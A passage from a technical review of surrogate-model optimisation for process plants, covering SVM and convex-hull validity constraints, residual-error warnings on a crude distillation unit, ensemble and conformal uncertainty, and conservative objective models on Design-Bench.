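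Only six of those 16 answers truly satisfied the constraint. As in the purity example, the solver had moved each one to the edge of what its local model permitted, so even a small error could make it violate the constraint.

On a food-aid problem with 5,000 recorded baskets, small decision trees fitted to 600 to 1,200 nearby records eventually led to the same basket as a neural network fitted to all 5,000. Each search with the trees was much smaller. Öztekin and colleagues also looked for the cheapest concrete mix with a predicted strength of 45 MPa, and some of their local models gave slightly cheaper mixes than the best from the global models. No one cast and tested the recommended mixes, so the lower cost may come from a better search or from a local model that overestimates strength.

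## A sulphur recovery unit: operating data with gaps and holes

A plant with two feed pumps may run one pump at low flow or both at high flow, and almost never in between, so its records form two clusters with a gap between them. Suppose four records of one scaled flow are at 1 and 2 with one pump and at 5 and 6 with both. Their convex hull is everything from 1 to 6, including the gap. An ellipsoid fitted to them is centred at their mean, 3.5, so the middle of the gap has the smallest Mahalanobis distance and counts as the most typical setting, although no records are there. With two or more inputs, records can also surround a hole or follow a curve, and a convex hull includes the hole and the space inside the curve.

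The hull was nevertheless an early way to keep a search near the data. Courrieu proposed it in 1994 as one of several validity domains for neural networks, and Kahrs and Marquardt used it in 2007 to optimise processes with hybrid models, which combine physical equations with fitted ones. In *Obey validity limits of data-driven models through topological data analysis* (2021), Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues argue that staying inside the hull is necessary but not sufficient for a surrogate to be valid. They first look for gaps and holes in the data, then choose between a hull and a more flexible boundary. They tried this method on records from a sulphur recovery unit in Priolo, Italy.

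### Finding gaps and holes with growing balls

Persistent homology finds clusters and holes in data by growing a ball around every record. Two records join when their balls meet, which happens once the balls' diameter, ε, reaches the distance between the records. The four flow records start as separate pieces, form two pieces at ε = 1, one for each pump mode, and merge into one at ε = 3. The gap between the two modes therefore lasts from ε = 1 to ε = 3, which is long compared with the spacing inside each cluster.

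Holes appear and disappear in a similar way. Four records at the corners of a square with sides of 1 join along the sides at ε = 1, which creates a hole. At ε = 1.41 the diagonals join too, and the hole fills in. The engineer plots the ε at which each feature appears against the ε at which it disappears. Short-lived features are usually noise, while long-lived ones suggest a real gap or hole. Schweidtmann and colleagues train a one-class SVM if there are any long-lived features and use the convex hull otherwise.

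The test can't detect every shape that a hull would misrepresent. For example, a banana-shaped dataset is a single piece with no hole, so its plot looks much like that of an oval one.

### The boundary that a one-class SVM learns

A one-class SVM allows a setting x if

f(x) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − x⁽ⁱ⁾‖²) − ρ ≥ 0

Each term in the sum is a bump centred on a record x⁽ⁱ⁾, and γ determines how narrow the bumps are. Training chooses the weights αᵢ, which add up to 1, and the threshold ρ. Records well inside the boundary have a weight of zero. The rest lie on or outside the boundary and are called support vectors.

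The engineer chooses ν, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the maximum fraction of training records that can fall outside the boundary and the minimum fraction that become support vectors. With ν = 0.03, the SVM can leave out up to 3% of the records, so the region doesn't have to stretch to include a few stray measurements.

The choice of γ matters more. These are the exact results for the four flow records, with ν low enough to keep all of them:

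| γ | Threshold ρ | Sum at 1.5 | Sum at 3.5 | Settings allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.00 | Little more than the four records |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 1 to 2 and 5 to 6 |
| 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 1 to 6 |

Only the middle value of γ gives a useful result. With γ = 20, the SVM rejects a flow of 1.5, halfway between two neighbouring records. With γ = 0.05, it accepts the whole gap, as the hull does.

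Schweidtmann and colleagues describe these effects in reverse, saying that a large γ makes the boundary too simple. Their tuning rule, which lowers γ until the number of support vectors stops falling much, nevertheless agrees with the formula. They acknowledge that choosing γ automatically is difficult.

### Eight shapes of data

Schweidtmann and colleagues drew eight two-input datasets in different shapes and calculated the output at each point with a modified Peaks function. They trained a small neural network on each dataset, then minimised its prediction under each constraint. The table compares the network's error at the chosen points.

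| Dataset | Long-lived gap or hole | Error with hull | Error with SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | No | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | Yes | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | No | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with hole | Yes | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with hole | Yes | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | Yes | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Oval | No | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Box 2 | No | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On the banana, the hull allowed the solver to reach (0.1, 2.0), between the two ends of the curve, where the network predicted −5.2 but the true value is about +3.3. With the SVM, the solver returned (0.3, −1.6), where the network predicted −4.3 and was off by only 0.11. That point is very close to the true function's best point inside the SVM's boundary.

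The method's rule would have led to using the hull for both the banana, where the topological test finds no gap or hole, and the plain box, where a few noisy records stretched the hull into a sparse area. These are two of the three largest errors in the table, and training an SVM every time would have avoided both.

But the SVM can also exclude a good setting. On the second box, the optimiser found a point with a predicted value of −4.2 under the hull constraint and one with −3.8 under the SVM constraint. Both predictions were accurate to 0.05, so the SVM constraint made the result about 0.4 worse without preventing any error.

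### Solving the problem in fewer variables

The SVM constraint makes the problem nonconvex, so a local solver may stop at a poor answer. Schweidtmann and colleagues therefore used global solvers based on branch and bound.

In the usual full-space formulation, every intermediate quantity is a variable with its own equation. Each support vector adds two variables, its distance from x and the height of its bump. The 67 support vectors of the second box therefore add 134 variables to those for the neural network, and a global solver may have to divide the ranges of all these variables. The reduced-space formulation substitutes the equations into one another until only the two inputs and one inequality remain.

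MAiNGO, the team's own solver, took 0.31 seconds on the second box in reduced space. Its full-space run had not finished at the 1,000-second limit, which gives the headline speed-up of more than 3,000 times. The smallest speed-up with MAiNGO was 583 times. With the commercial solver BARON, the speed-up was between 5 and 22 times on the problems where both runs finished, because BARON adds intermediate variables. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on how the solver calculates its bounds.

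Zhu and Burer note that the SVM constraint is neither convex nor expressible in a mixed-integer program. This may help explain why the SVM was so slow in Shi and colleagues' benchmark.

### One setting for the sulphur recovery unit

A sulphur recovery unit removes hydrogen sulphide from refinery gases. A furnace burns some of the hydrogen sulphide to sulphur dioxide, and two catalytic reactors then combine the sulphur dioxide with the remaining hydrogen sulphide to form sulphur and water. The reaction uses two molecules of hydrogen sulphide for each molecule of sulphur dioxide. Too much air in the furnace leaves excess sulphur dioxide, and too little leaves excess hydrogen sulphide. Operators can correct the balance with a secondary air flow.

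The records are public as OpenML's *sulfur* (2016), a dataset of five gas and air flows and the concentrations of the two gases in the tail gas that leaves the unit. OpenML lists 10,081 records, and Schweidtmann and colleagues trained on the first 90% of them. They fitted one small neural network to each concentration. Both networks take 20 inputs, which are the five flows at the current time step and at 5, 7 and 9 steps earlier. The objective was to minimise

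|c(H₂S) − 2c(SO₂)|

where c is a predicted concentration. The solver could vary only the current secondary air flow, and the other 19 inputs stayed at values from a randomly chosen moment in the records.

With persistent homology, the team found several long-lived holes and a separate cluster in the 20-dimensional data, so they used an SVM. The solver found the best air flow, 0.266 in scaled units, in 0.33 seconds. The predicted imbalance at that flow was 0.000013.

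The paper does not report an optimum under box bounds or a convex hull, so it can't show that the SVM prevented a bad answer. The objective cannot go below zero, and the solver almost reached zero with the SVM constraint, so a looser constraint could not have noticeably improved the predicted result. If the networks predict a balance at only one air flow, box bounds would probably have led to the same setting.

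The paper also does not report a trial on the plant. Schweidtmann and colleagues had no physical model of the unit, so they did not simulate repeated control moves. The recorded air flow had been falling, from 0.198 to 0.192 to 0.174, when the solver raised it to 0.266. The optimisation problem had no rate limit or move penalty, and the paper does not discuss whether so large a change would upset the furnace.

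The predicted balance may also be wrong for two more reasons, neither of which a data-region constraint would correct. First, the data are scaled. If the two concentrations have different scales, a ratio of 2 to 1 in scaled units is not 2 to 1 in the gas, and the paper does not mention converting them back. Second, if a controller was already adjusting the secondary air in response to the tail gas, the records would mix the effect of the air on the gas with the controller's response to the gas. A network can predict concentrations well from such records and still be wrong about what a change in air flow would do.

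With 19 inputs fixed, the SVM may also sometimes reject every possible air flow. The solver then finds no solution, and the plant needs a fallback.

### Gaps in many dimensions

A real hole is harder to tell from noise when there are many inputs. In *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) placed points on a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every coordinate. The circle has a diameter of 2, but noise alone puts two points about √(2 × 50) × 0.25 = 2.5 apart. The real hole could not be distinguished from the many false ones. They recovered it by measuring distances with random walks between neighbouring points, a method they tested on synthetic and genetic data.

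The sulphur data have 20 dimensions, but successive values of the same flow are closely related, so noise may be less of a problem than this example suggests. But the time lags could also create holes, because an oscillating flow traces a loop when plotted against its earlier values, even if it passes through every setting in its range.

A real gap can also have different causes. Intermediate flows may be missing because they make a compressor unstable, or only because the production schedule never required them. The records look the same in both cases, and the SVM excludes the gap either way. An engineer who knows the cause can decide whether a careful trial in the gap is worthwhile.

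### Later work on gaps and fixed boundaries

A simpler way to exclude gaps is to sort the records into clusters and give each cluster its own hull. In *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, Maragno and colleagues do this with one yes-or-no variable u per cluster. Exactly one u equals 1, and the weights on each cluster's records must add up to that cluster's u, so the solver can average records only within a single cluster. For the two-pump plant, this allows flows from 1 to 2 and from 5 to 6. The method needs no γ, but the hulls still include any hole inside a cluster. They also include the hollow of banana-shaped data unless the clustering splits the curve into pieces.

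Mukherjee, Soderstrom and colleagues (2026) also use topological methods for plant monitoring in *Topological Data Analysis for High-Dimensional Dynamic Process Monitoring*. They detect abnormal events in real industrial measurements by tracking how the numbers of connected pieces and holes change over time. Their method does not restrict an optimiser.

Elsheikh, Ortmanns and colleagues (2023) have since used the SVM in a full control loop, in *Control of an Industrial Distillation Column Using a Hybrid Model*. They predicted a column's behaviour with simplified physical equations and a neural network that corrects the equations' errors. To reduce the problem of high dimensions, they trained the SVM on three principal components instead of the raw inputs. Their controller can operate outside the SVM's boundary, but the weight it gives the network's correction falls smoothly from almost 1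 at the boundary to almost 0 just beyond it. Far from the data, the controller therefore falls back on the physical equations.

Elsheikh and colleagues tested this on a detailed simulator of the column. When the feed dropped by about 40%, the column left the SVM's region and the correction faded out. A controller with only the simplified equations took about three hours to bring the top product back to its target purity, and the weighted controller behaved the same way. A controller that kept the full correction was much faster, so the network was still accurate outside the SVM's region.

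They then let the controller widen the region while the column ran. If the column has been outside the region for four steps, the software compares the network's recent predictions with a simple baseline that assumes the error of the physical equations stays constant. If the network did better, the software retrains the SVM with the new measurements included. The controller tracked the target purity better this way than with a fixed region. However, it could collect the new measurements only because the drop in feed had already pushed the column outside the boundary, where an optimiser with a fixed SVM constraint would not have moved it.

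## A crude distillation unit: answers inside the data where the model is still weak

Elsheikh and colleagues' network stayed accurate outside the SVM boundary around its training data. A surrogate can also be inaccurate at a setting well inside its training data.

*Two-stage Residual Learning for Modelling Strength-Informed Optimisation of Thermal Systems* (October 2026), by Ansar, Ashraf and colleagues, tests for answers that lie inside the data but where the surrogate is still weak. Its test case is a crude distillation unit, which heats a refinery's crude oil and separates it by boiling point into products such as naphtha, kerosene and fuel oil. A Mahalanobis constraint keeps the solver near the data, as in the gas-turbine studies, and a second network then estimates the surrogate's error at each answer.

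### A network that predicts another network's error

The data are 817 steady-state runs of a simulator of a real unit that processes 81 kg of crude per second. Each run uses a different blend of four crudes (Basrah, Arab Heavy, Arab Medium and Kuwait). The surrogates have seven inputs: the flow of each crude, the heat supplied by a reboiler, and the heat removed by each of two condensers. They predict six product flows and the unit's CO₂ emissions, with a separate base network for each output.

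Ansar and colleagues trained the networks on 70% of the runs and split the rest equally between validation and testing. For fuel oil, the heaviest product, the base network had a test R² above 0.999 and a typical error of 10.3 g/s, against an average flow of 46 kg/s.

They then froze the base network and calculated its error on every run:

residual = simulated flow − predicted flow

A second network learned to predict this residual from the same seven inputs. Adding its prediction to the base prediction gives a corrected flow. The absolute value of the predicted residual is the warning score, which can be computed even at a setting that nobody has simulated.

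This works only if the base network's errors follow a pattern that the second network can learn. The errors for fuel oil did, and the correction reduced the test error to 4.7 g/s. But the correction increased the error for light naphtha from 10.9 to 18.7 g/s and for CO₂ from 0.78 to 2.55 kg/h. Ansar and colleagues calculated warnings only for fuel oil, because its validation error had improved most. The other six outputs, including those whose errors the second network could not predict, have no warnings.

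### Setting the threshold

The validation runs show how large a score should count as a warning, because both the score and the true error are known for each of them. Ansar and colleagues called an error high if it was above a chosen percentile of the validation errors, and flagged a run if its score was above a chosen percentile of the scores. They tried every pair of percentiles from 80 to 95 and kept the pair with the highest

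F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged runs that have high errors, and recall is the share of high-error runs that are flagged. The best pair of cutoffs was the 94th percentile for errors and the 93rd for scores, which put the score threshold at 11.92 g/s. An answer that scores below this threshold is in a "good modelled region", and any other is in a "weak" one.

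The score flagged 12 of the 123 test runs. Ten of those had high errors, and the score missed one other high-error run. This is a good result, but it rests on little evidence because only seven or eight validation runs were above the 94th percentile. The threshold also marks the worst few per cent of errors, however small they are, so the procedure would label some settings weak even for a nearly perfect surrogate. Ansar and colleagues note that engineers could instead use an accepted error limit, if the plant has one.

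### Eight weak answers

The optimisation maximised the six product flows, each scaled by its recorded range, minus the scaled reboiler and condenser loads. Total crude flow had to be between 80 and 82 kg/s and within 2 kg/s of the total predicted product. The solver ran with seven CO₂ limits and once without a limit.

| CO₂ limit (kg/h) | Predicted CO₂ (kg/h) | Corrected fuel oil (kg/s) | Warning score (g/s) |
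|---|---|---|---|
| 8,198.8 | 8,198.8 | 44.21 | 13.1 |
| 8,240.2 | 8,235.2 | 44.22 | 26.1 |
| 8,281.5 | 8,276.5 | 44.23 | 35.1 |
| 8,322.8 | 8,317.8 | 44.25 | 49.7 |
| 8,364.2 | 8,359.2 | 44.26 | 65.7 |
| 8,405.5 | 8,400.5 | 44.28 | 84.3 |
| 8,446.8 | 8,441.8 | 44.30 | 101.5 |
| None | 8,198.8 | 44.21 | 13.1 |

All eight answers satisfied the Mahalanobis constraint, and all eight were weak.

In every row of the table, subtracting the score from the corrected fuel-oil flow gives about 44.20 kg/s, the lowest flow in the records. The solver therefore seems to have pushed predicted fuel oil down to its lower limit each time, probably because a kilogram of a lighter product usually adds more to the objective. The base network's predictions were too low there, so the simulator would probably give more fuel oil than predicted.

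With no limit on CO₂, the solver chose the lowest emissions on record, as expected from an objective that penalises reboiler heat. Raising a cap should not change that answer, yet six answers in the CO₂ column have higher emissions, each exactly 5.0 kg/h below its cap. The optimisation problem includes a lower limit on CO₂, and perhaps each run moved it to just below the cap. If so, with only a cap, the solver would not have chosen the answers with the largest scores. The answer it chose with no limit has a score of 13.1 g/s, only 10% above the threshold.

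### How much the errors matter

The largest score, a fuel-oil error of 101.5 g/s, is about 0.2% of the flow, and the threshold of 11.92 g/s is about 0.03%. The simulator matches the real unit's flows only to within a few per cent, and a 1% error would be about 440 g/s, more than four times the largest score. The optimisation also allows a mismatch of 2 kg/s between crude and products, about twenty times the largest score.

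For most operating decisions, then, the model's weakness would make no practical difference, but it could matter to an engineer comparing options that differ very little. Corrected fuel oil varies by only 0.09 kg/s across the eight answers, and apparently all of that variation comes from the second network.

The largest scores are also uncertain. The second network learned from errors that were typically about 10 g/s, so its prediction of a 101.5 g/s error is probably an extrapolation. That prediction is a reason to check the answer, but a poor estimate of how wrong the answer is.

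### Local error and data density

Ansar and colleagues also fixed the flow of Arab Heavy at nine levels and optimised everything else. At targets from 51.73 down to 19.48 kg/s, the scores were between 6.0 and 11.0 g/s, so the answers were in the good region. At the three lowest targets, where Arab Medium and Kuwait replaced most of the missing Arab Heavy, the scores were 12.3, 14.6 and 23.7 g/s.

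The records average 19.9 kg/s of Arab Heavy. One of the good answers uses 51.2 kg/s, more than three standard deviations above the mean. The first weak one uses 12.4 kg/s, less than one standard deviation below the mean. For this variable at least, the surrogate's predicted error did not simply grow with distance from the mean.

But a low score is less reassuring where data are scarce. Few runs contain as much as 51 kg/s of Arab Heavy, so the second network had few errors to learn from at such high flows. An engineer therefore needs both the score and a constraint that keeps the search within the data region.

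### Simulator results treated as decisions

A script produced the 817 runs by writing four blend fractions into the simulator, waiting for the calculation to converge, and reading back the other variables. The reboiler and condenser loads therefore appear to be results of the blend, which would also explain why reboiler heat varied by only 3.5% of its mean. In the optimisation, however, the solver can set all three loads, and lowering them improves the objective. This is the same mistake as letting a solver set a fired heater's stack temperature.

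With total feed fixed, the four fractions give three degrees of freedom, so the runs lie on a three-dimensional surface in a seven-dimensional input space. The solver can leave this surface by keeping the blend fixed and lowering the reboiler heat. Operators of a real unit might be able to do that, but the runs contain no data on what would happen to the products. The Mahalanobis constraint limits such moves but doesn't prevent them, because it describes only the linear relationship between the blend and the loads. The warning score also helps little, because the second network learned only from runs on the surface too.

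*Microdroplet Generator Surrogate Enhancement and Inverse Design Through an Uncertainty-Guided Framework* (Harispe, Gerard and Kler, 2026) avoids this problem for a device that makes tiny droplets. Its networks have seven inputs, but the solver chooses only five, and the software calculates the other two from them using known formulas. The refinery problem could work the same way if extra networks predicted the three loads from the blend.

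The objective also rewards producing light gases, which the surrogate failed to predict. Its test R² for gas was −2.17, so always predicting the test-run average would have been more accurate. Half of all runs produced no gas, and the most any run produced was 0.32 kg/s. Because the objective scales each product by its own range, an extra kilogram of gas counts about five times as much as one of kerosene and eleven times as much as one of fuel oil.

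The harm may be small. An R² near zero on the training runs suggests that the gas network predicts almost the same flow everywhere, so the gas term would have little effect on the setpoints the solver chooses. But the paper does not report the predicted gas flows at its solutions. Leaving gas out of the objective would have been safer, since gas averages only 0.004% of the feed.

The team could have tested all of this by using the existing script to enter each recommended blend into the simulator, then comparing the resulting loads and product flows with the solver's. The paper reports no such runs and says the solutions still need checking by simulator or plant trial.

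### The same warning on a gas turbine

Ansar and colleagues repeated the method on records from a 395 MW gas turbine, where noise makes errors harder to predict. The second network reduced the heat-rate error on test records from 151 to 105 kJ/kWh, but it was only moderately useful as a warning. It flagged 20 of the 109 test records, 12 of which had high errors, and missed 10 other records with high errors.

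They then maximised predicted efficiency at five fuel flows. The implied heat rate in the table below is 3,600 kJ/kWh divided by the predicted efficiency, the same energy identity used to show that the answer for 390 MW was impossible. The implied and base heat rates are calculated here from the published results.

| Fuel flow (lb/s) | Predicted efficiency | Implied heat rate (kJ/kWh) | Base heat rate (kJ/kWh) | Corrected heat rate (kJ/kWh) | Label |
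|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32.81 | 38.74% | 9,293 | 9,671 | 9,208 | Weak |
| 37.07 | 41.30% | 8,717 | 9,152 | 8,727 | Weak |
| 41.32 | 42.94% | 8,384 | 8,662 | 8,432 | Weak |
| 45.58 | 43.05% | 8,362 | 8,587 | 8,481 | Good |
| 49.83 | 42.44% | 8,483 | 8,363 | 8,526 | Weak |

In every row, the correction moves the heat rate closer to the implied value. This is good evidence that the second network learned something real, because the efficiency network is a separate model.

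The labels match these differences less well. At 45.58 lb/s, the label is "good", although the base prediction differs from the implied value by 225 kJ/kWh, which is above the 209 threshold for a high error. At 49.83 lb/s, the label is "weak", although the difference is only 120 kJ/kWh. The efficiency network's own typical error is equivalent to about 90 kJ/kWh, so this comparison can't prove either label wrong.

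The only good answer also has a predicted efficiency of 43.05%, which is both the highest on record and the upper limit in the problem. The solver was maximising efficiency, but the warning covers only heat rate.

The paper also draws a band around each corrected prediction, with a half-width of about half the warning score. This band is not a confidence interval. At 45.58 lb/s, its half-width is 50 kJ/kWh, less than half the corrected predictions' typical test error of 105 kJ/kWh.

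### When several networks agree on a wrong answer

A more common warning is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. If their predictions differ widely, the data probably do not determine the answer. But *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that this method does not directly compare a new input with the training inputs. It fails when the networks are wrong in the same way.

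Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained ten networks on 85 simulations of a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier. A band of two standard deviations around the networks' average prediction should contain the true displacement about 95% of the time. On five held-out simulations, the band contained it at an average of 42% of time steps. In one of those simulations the figure was only 5%, and nine of the ten networks agreed closely but shared an error.

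Chavare also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random parts of one network switched off. Its band contained the true value at every time step but was nearly twice as wide on average, and its predictions were less accurate.

Harispe and colleagues found that near-unanimous agreement can be wrong too. They used 20 networks to predict how their device would form droplets, and picked roughly 200 settings at which at least 18 networks predicted steady dripping. A detailed flow simulation confirmed steady dripping at only about 140 of them. They had chosen the settings from areas where a related ensemble disagreed about droplet size, so the error rate would be lower at ordinary settings.

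Surrogates can also share errors that make the solver's chosen designs look better than they are. In *CHORD* (2026), a paper on designing stellarators, a type of fusion device, every surrogate tested slightly overestimated the quality of the designs the search selected. The simulated values of the main quality measure, where lower is better, were about 10% to 20% higher than predicted. Averaging these surrogates would not have removed the bias.

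How closely an ensemble's spread follows the real error also depends on the type of network. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) reports correlations between spread and error above 0.5 for all its ensembles of ordinary, fully connected networks, but below 0.5 for all its ensembles of networks that model how a compressed state changes over time.

### Variances and intervals at points a solver chose

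A Gaussian process is a surrogate that gives a variance with each prediction. The variance usually grows with distance from the data, at a rate that depends on assumptions about how smooth the true function is. If those assumptions are wrong, the variance can be far too small.

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *DEUP* with data from 0 to 0.5 and from 1.5 to 2. In the gap between them, the true function went well outside the Gaussian process's one-standard-deviation band. When they added five points and refitted the model, its standard deviation fell almost to zero everywhere, although the model was still wrong in places.

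Their remedy, a forerunner of Ansar and colleagues' method, is a second model that learns the first one's actual errors. When new data keep arriving, they also give the second model an estimate of data density and the first model's variance as inputs. The refinery's second network has neither input, and a density estimate might help it identify blends on which it has little data.

In an experiment in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022), intervals from Gaussian processes contained the true value about as often as expected on randomly held-out points, but their coverage varied wildly at the points the optimiser chose.

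Standard conformal prediction also loses its guarantee at points chosen by a solver. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) restores the guarantee by weighting each record by how common its inputs are among the optimiser's designs relative to the training data. Errors on inputs that are ten times as common among the designs count ten times as much. The intervals widen as the designs move away from the data.

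To calculate the weights, an engineer must know how likely the design procedure is to propose each input. Fannjiang and colleagues knew these probabilities because they tested the method on proteins that their software had sampled at random, favouring those with high predictions. The refinery's solver returns a single point instead of sampling from a distribution, so the method does not apply to it directly.

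A safety margin based on conformal intervals can also be too large to use. Ovalle and colleagues warn that if the surrogate is poor, the intervals may become so wide that no setting satisfies the problem's constraints.

### Checking the path as well as the destination

A plant moving to a new setpoint passes through many other states, and the surrogate may be weak at some of them. Affinita, Xu and colleagues faced this problem in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026), where they optimised a glider's wing together with its flight. Their surrogate, NeuralFoil, predicts the forces on a wing section and returns a confidence between 0 and 1. They required a confidence of at least 0.6 near every condition the glider met in flight. Requiring it at all possible conditions could have ruled out good wings because of conditions they would never meet.

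For a short landing, removing this constraint lowered the predicted objective value from 192 to 160. But the confidence fell almost to zero, and the upper surface of the wing section crossed the lower one. XFoil, the program that had generated NeuralFoil's training data, failed to converge at 92% of the conditions near the flight path, and the median error at the rest was 13%. With the constraint, the median error was 3.5%.

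According to *NeuralFoil* (2025), the network learned this confidence from whether XFoil had converged, and an added Mahalanobis term makes it fall towards zero far from the data. It doesn't directly measure prediction error, so it could be high at a condition where XFoil converges easily but NeuralFoil predicts the forces badly. It also can't reveal errors in XFoil itself.

### Using a warning during or after the search

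Ansar and colleagues calculate their score only after the solver has finished. The solver therefore can't seek out settings where the score is wrongly low, but it also can't avoid settings where the model is weak. In the CO₂ runs, all eight answers fell where the model was weak, so an engineer would have had no better one to use.

Harispe and colleagues add their warnings to the search as penalties. One penalty is the share of networks that give steady dripping a probability of 75% or less. The penalty for missing the target droplet size levels off at 1, so that a large miss does not outweigh the warnings. If half the networks fall at or below the 75% threshold, the penalty is 0.5, about the same as for missing the target size by 5.5%. This steers the solver away from doubtful settings, but it also rewards settings where the networks are confident and wrong. Another way to influence the search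 is to train the surrogate itself to be pessimistic about unfamiliar inputs.

A warning can also determine which answers need a slower check. *Continually learning neural-operator surrogate for three-dimensional airborne electromagnetic Bayesian inversion* (2026), a paper on surveying underground rock, uses the surrogate when five networks agree closely enough and the full physical solver otherwise. A refinery could do the same with its simulator, but answers wrongly labelled good would still go unchecked.

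## Offline design benchmarks: training the model to be pessimistic away from its data

A solver will tend to avoid inputs unlike the surrogate's training data if the surrogate predicts poor results for them. Machine-learning researchers developed such conservative surrogates for offline model-based optimisation, in which an algorithm must propose a better design using only a fixed set of past designs and their measured results, without any new trials. An engineer who has plant records but no simulator faces much the same task.

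*Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a survey by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), contrasts offline searches with those that can run new trials. Searches that can run trials often try uncertain designs on purpose, because each trial improves the model. An offline search gets no such benefit, so it usually avoids uncertain designs.

An offline search can't avoid every design outside its records and still improve on them. Suppose the true score is −x² − y², and the records include (0, 3) and (3, 0), which both score −9. A search using a model that has learned the separate effect of each variable can combine the better x with the better y and propose (0, 0), which scores 0. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) uses the same function to explain how an offline search can beat every record. According to the paper, the best designs usually lie in the tail of the data, where a search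 that stays very close to typical records may never find them.

### How gradient ascent finds overrated designs

The simplest offline method fits a neural network f̂ to the records, starts from a good record and repeats

x ← x + η ∇f̂(x)

where ∇f̂(x) is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest and η sets the step size. The prediction is the true score f plus an error e, so each step follows ∇f + ∇e. Away from the records, where the error can grow quickly, the search climbs the error as readily as the true score.

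Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly so that a network gives a confident wrong answer. Attackers make them by holding the network fixed and following its derivatives with respect to the input. A design search does almost the same calculation, and it can exploit the model's errors without any attacker because it favours high predictions whether or not they are correct.

In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021), Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues call the resemblance superficial. Making the network smoother is one defence against adversarial examples, but it may not help if the true function itself changes sharply. In one of the benchmark's robot tasks, a small change to the angle of one leg can ruin an otherwise good design.

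### Conservative objective models

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues train the network to give lower predictions at the inputs that gradient ascent finds. Their conservative objective models (COMs) adapt an idea from conservative reinforcement learning, which engineers have since used on real equipment. Each training step has three parts:

1. Take a batch of records.
2. Run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current network from each record, and keep the end points.
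3. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss.

The loss is

L = ½ E_D[(f̂(x) − y)²] + α (E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)])

Here E_D is an average over the records and E_μ is an average over the end points. The first term is ordinary regression. The second lowers predictions at the end points, and the third raises them at the records. The third term is needed because training could otherwise reduce the loss by lowering every prediction, including those for designs in the records. When both terms are present, lowering every prediction by the same amount changes both averages equally, and the changes cancel.

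An idealised case shows how the terms balance. Suppose the network can set its prediction at each input independently, the measurements have no noise, and the end points stay fixed. Let D(x) be the share of records at x and μ(x) the share of end points. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

f̂(x) = f(x) − α (μ(x)/D(x) − 1)

If half the records are at A and half at B, but 90% of the ascents end at B, the prediction at B is 0.8α too low and the prediction at A is 0.8α too high. Averaged over the end points, predictions are 0.64α too low. The average prediction over the end points is never too high, because the average of μ/D over them is always at least 1.

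Where there are no records, D(x) is zero and the formula has no finite answer. In a real network, the prediction does not fall for ever, because predictions at neighbouring inputs are linked and the ascent stops visiting inputs once their predictions are low.

The weight α is hard to choose by hand because its effect depends on the scale of the results. Trabucco and colleagues instead set a cap τ on the difference between the two averages:

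E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)] ≤ τ

Training raises α when the difference exceeds the cap, τ, and lowers it otherwise. With the results scaled to a standard deviation of 1, τ was 0.5 for every task with continuous variables and 2 for every task with discrete ones.

The final search also takes 50 steps from a record, so it should stay among inputs where training has already corrected the network.

### What the lower-bound result guarantees

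Trabucco and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough,

E_μ[f̂(x)] ≤ E_μ[f(x)]

On average, then, the network does not overestimate the designs that gradient ascent finds. Unlike the idealised case, their proof does not need records at every end point, but it makes other assumptions:

- The true function and the network each have a limited slope, and the network's limit is sufficiently larger.
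- The network behaves like an extremely wide one trained in very small steps, so that each step changes its predictions almost linearly.
- Random noise spreads the end points over the whole input space.

The result applies to an average, so the network can still overestimate individual designs. The bound is looser for the single design that the final search returns, by an amount that depends on how far that design is from the other end points. The result also requires a large α, whereas in practice α is adjusted during training to meet the cap. A network that predicted terrible results everywhere would also satisfy the lower bound, so satisfying it does not show that a design is good.

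### A one-variable example

Suppose the true score is 4x − x², which peaks at x = 2, and the only records are a score of 0 at x = 0 and a score of 3 at x = 1. The solver can choose any x from 0 to 4. Every curve of the form (3 + k)x − kx² passes through both records, so the regression term is the same for all of them. The penalty varies with k because the curves differ beyond the data.

If each ascent continues to the top of the curve or to the bound at 4, the results are:

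| k | Surrogate | Solver's x | Predicted score | True score | Difference limited by the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3x | 4 | 12 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.5x − 0.5x² | 3.5 | 6.13 | 1.75 | 4.63 |
| 1 | 4x − x² | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5x − 2x² | 1.25 | 3.13 | 3.44 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 6x − 3x² | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

Suppose training starts with the straight line and bends it downwards until it meets the cap. With a cap of 2.5, the solver finds the true optimum, well outside the data. With a cap of 1.63, the surrogate is too pessimistic, but the solver still improves on the best record. With a cap of 1.5, the solver returns the best record, and a lower cap would force the curve away from the records. A cap of 4.63 is too loose, and the solver's answer is worse than the best record.

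### Results on Design-Bench

Trabucco, Geng and colleagues compared COMs with other methods on eight tasks. Most tasks leave the best designs out of the data the algorithm gets. For the Ant robot, for example, it gets only the worst 10,004 of 25,009 designs. Each method proposes 128 designs, and an oracle, the function the benchmark treats as the truth, scores them. The table gives the best of the 128 scores, averaged over eight runs.

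| Task | Design | Best visible record | Gradient ascent | COMs | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
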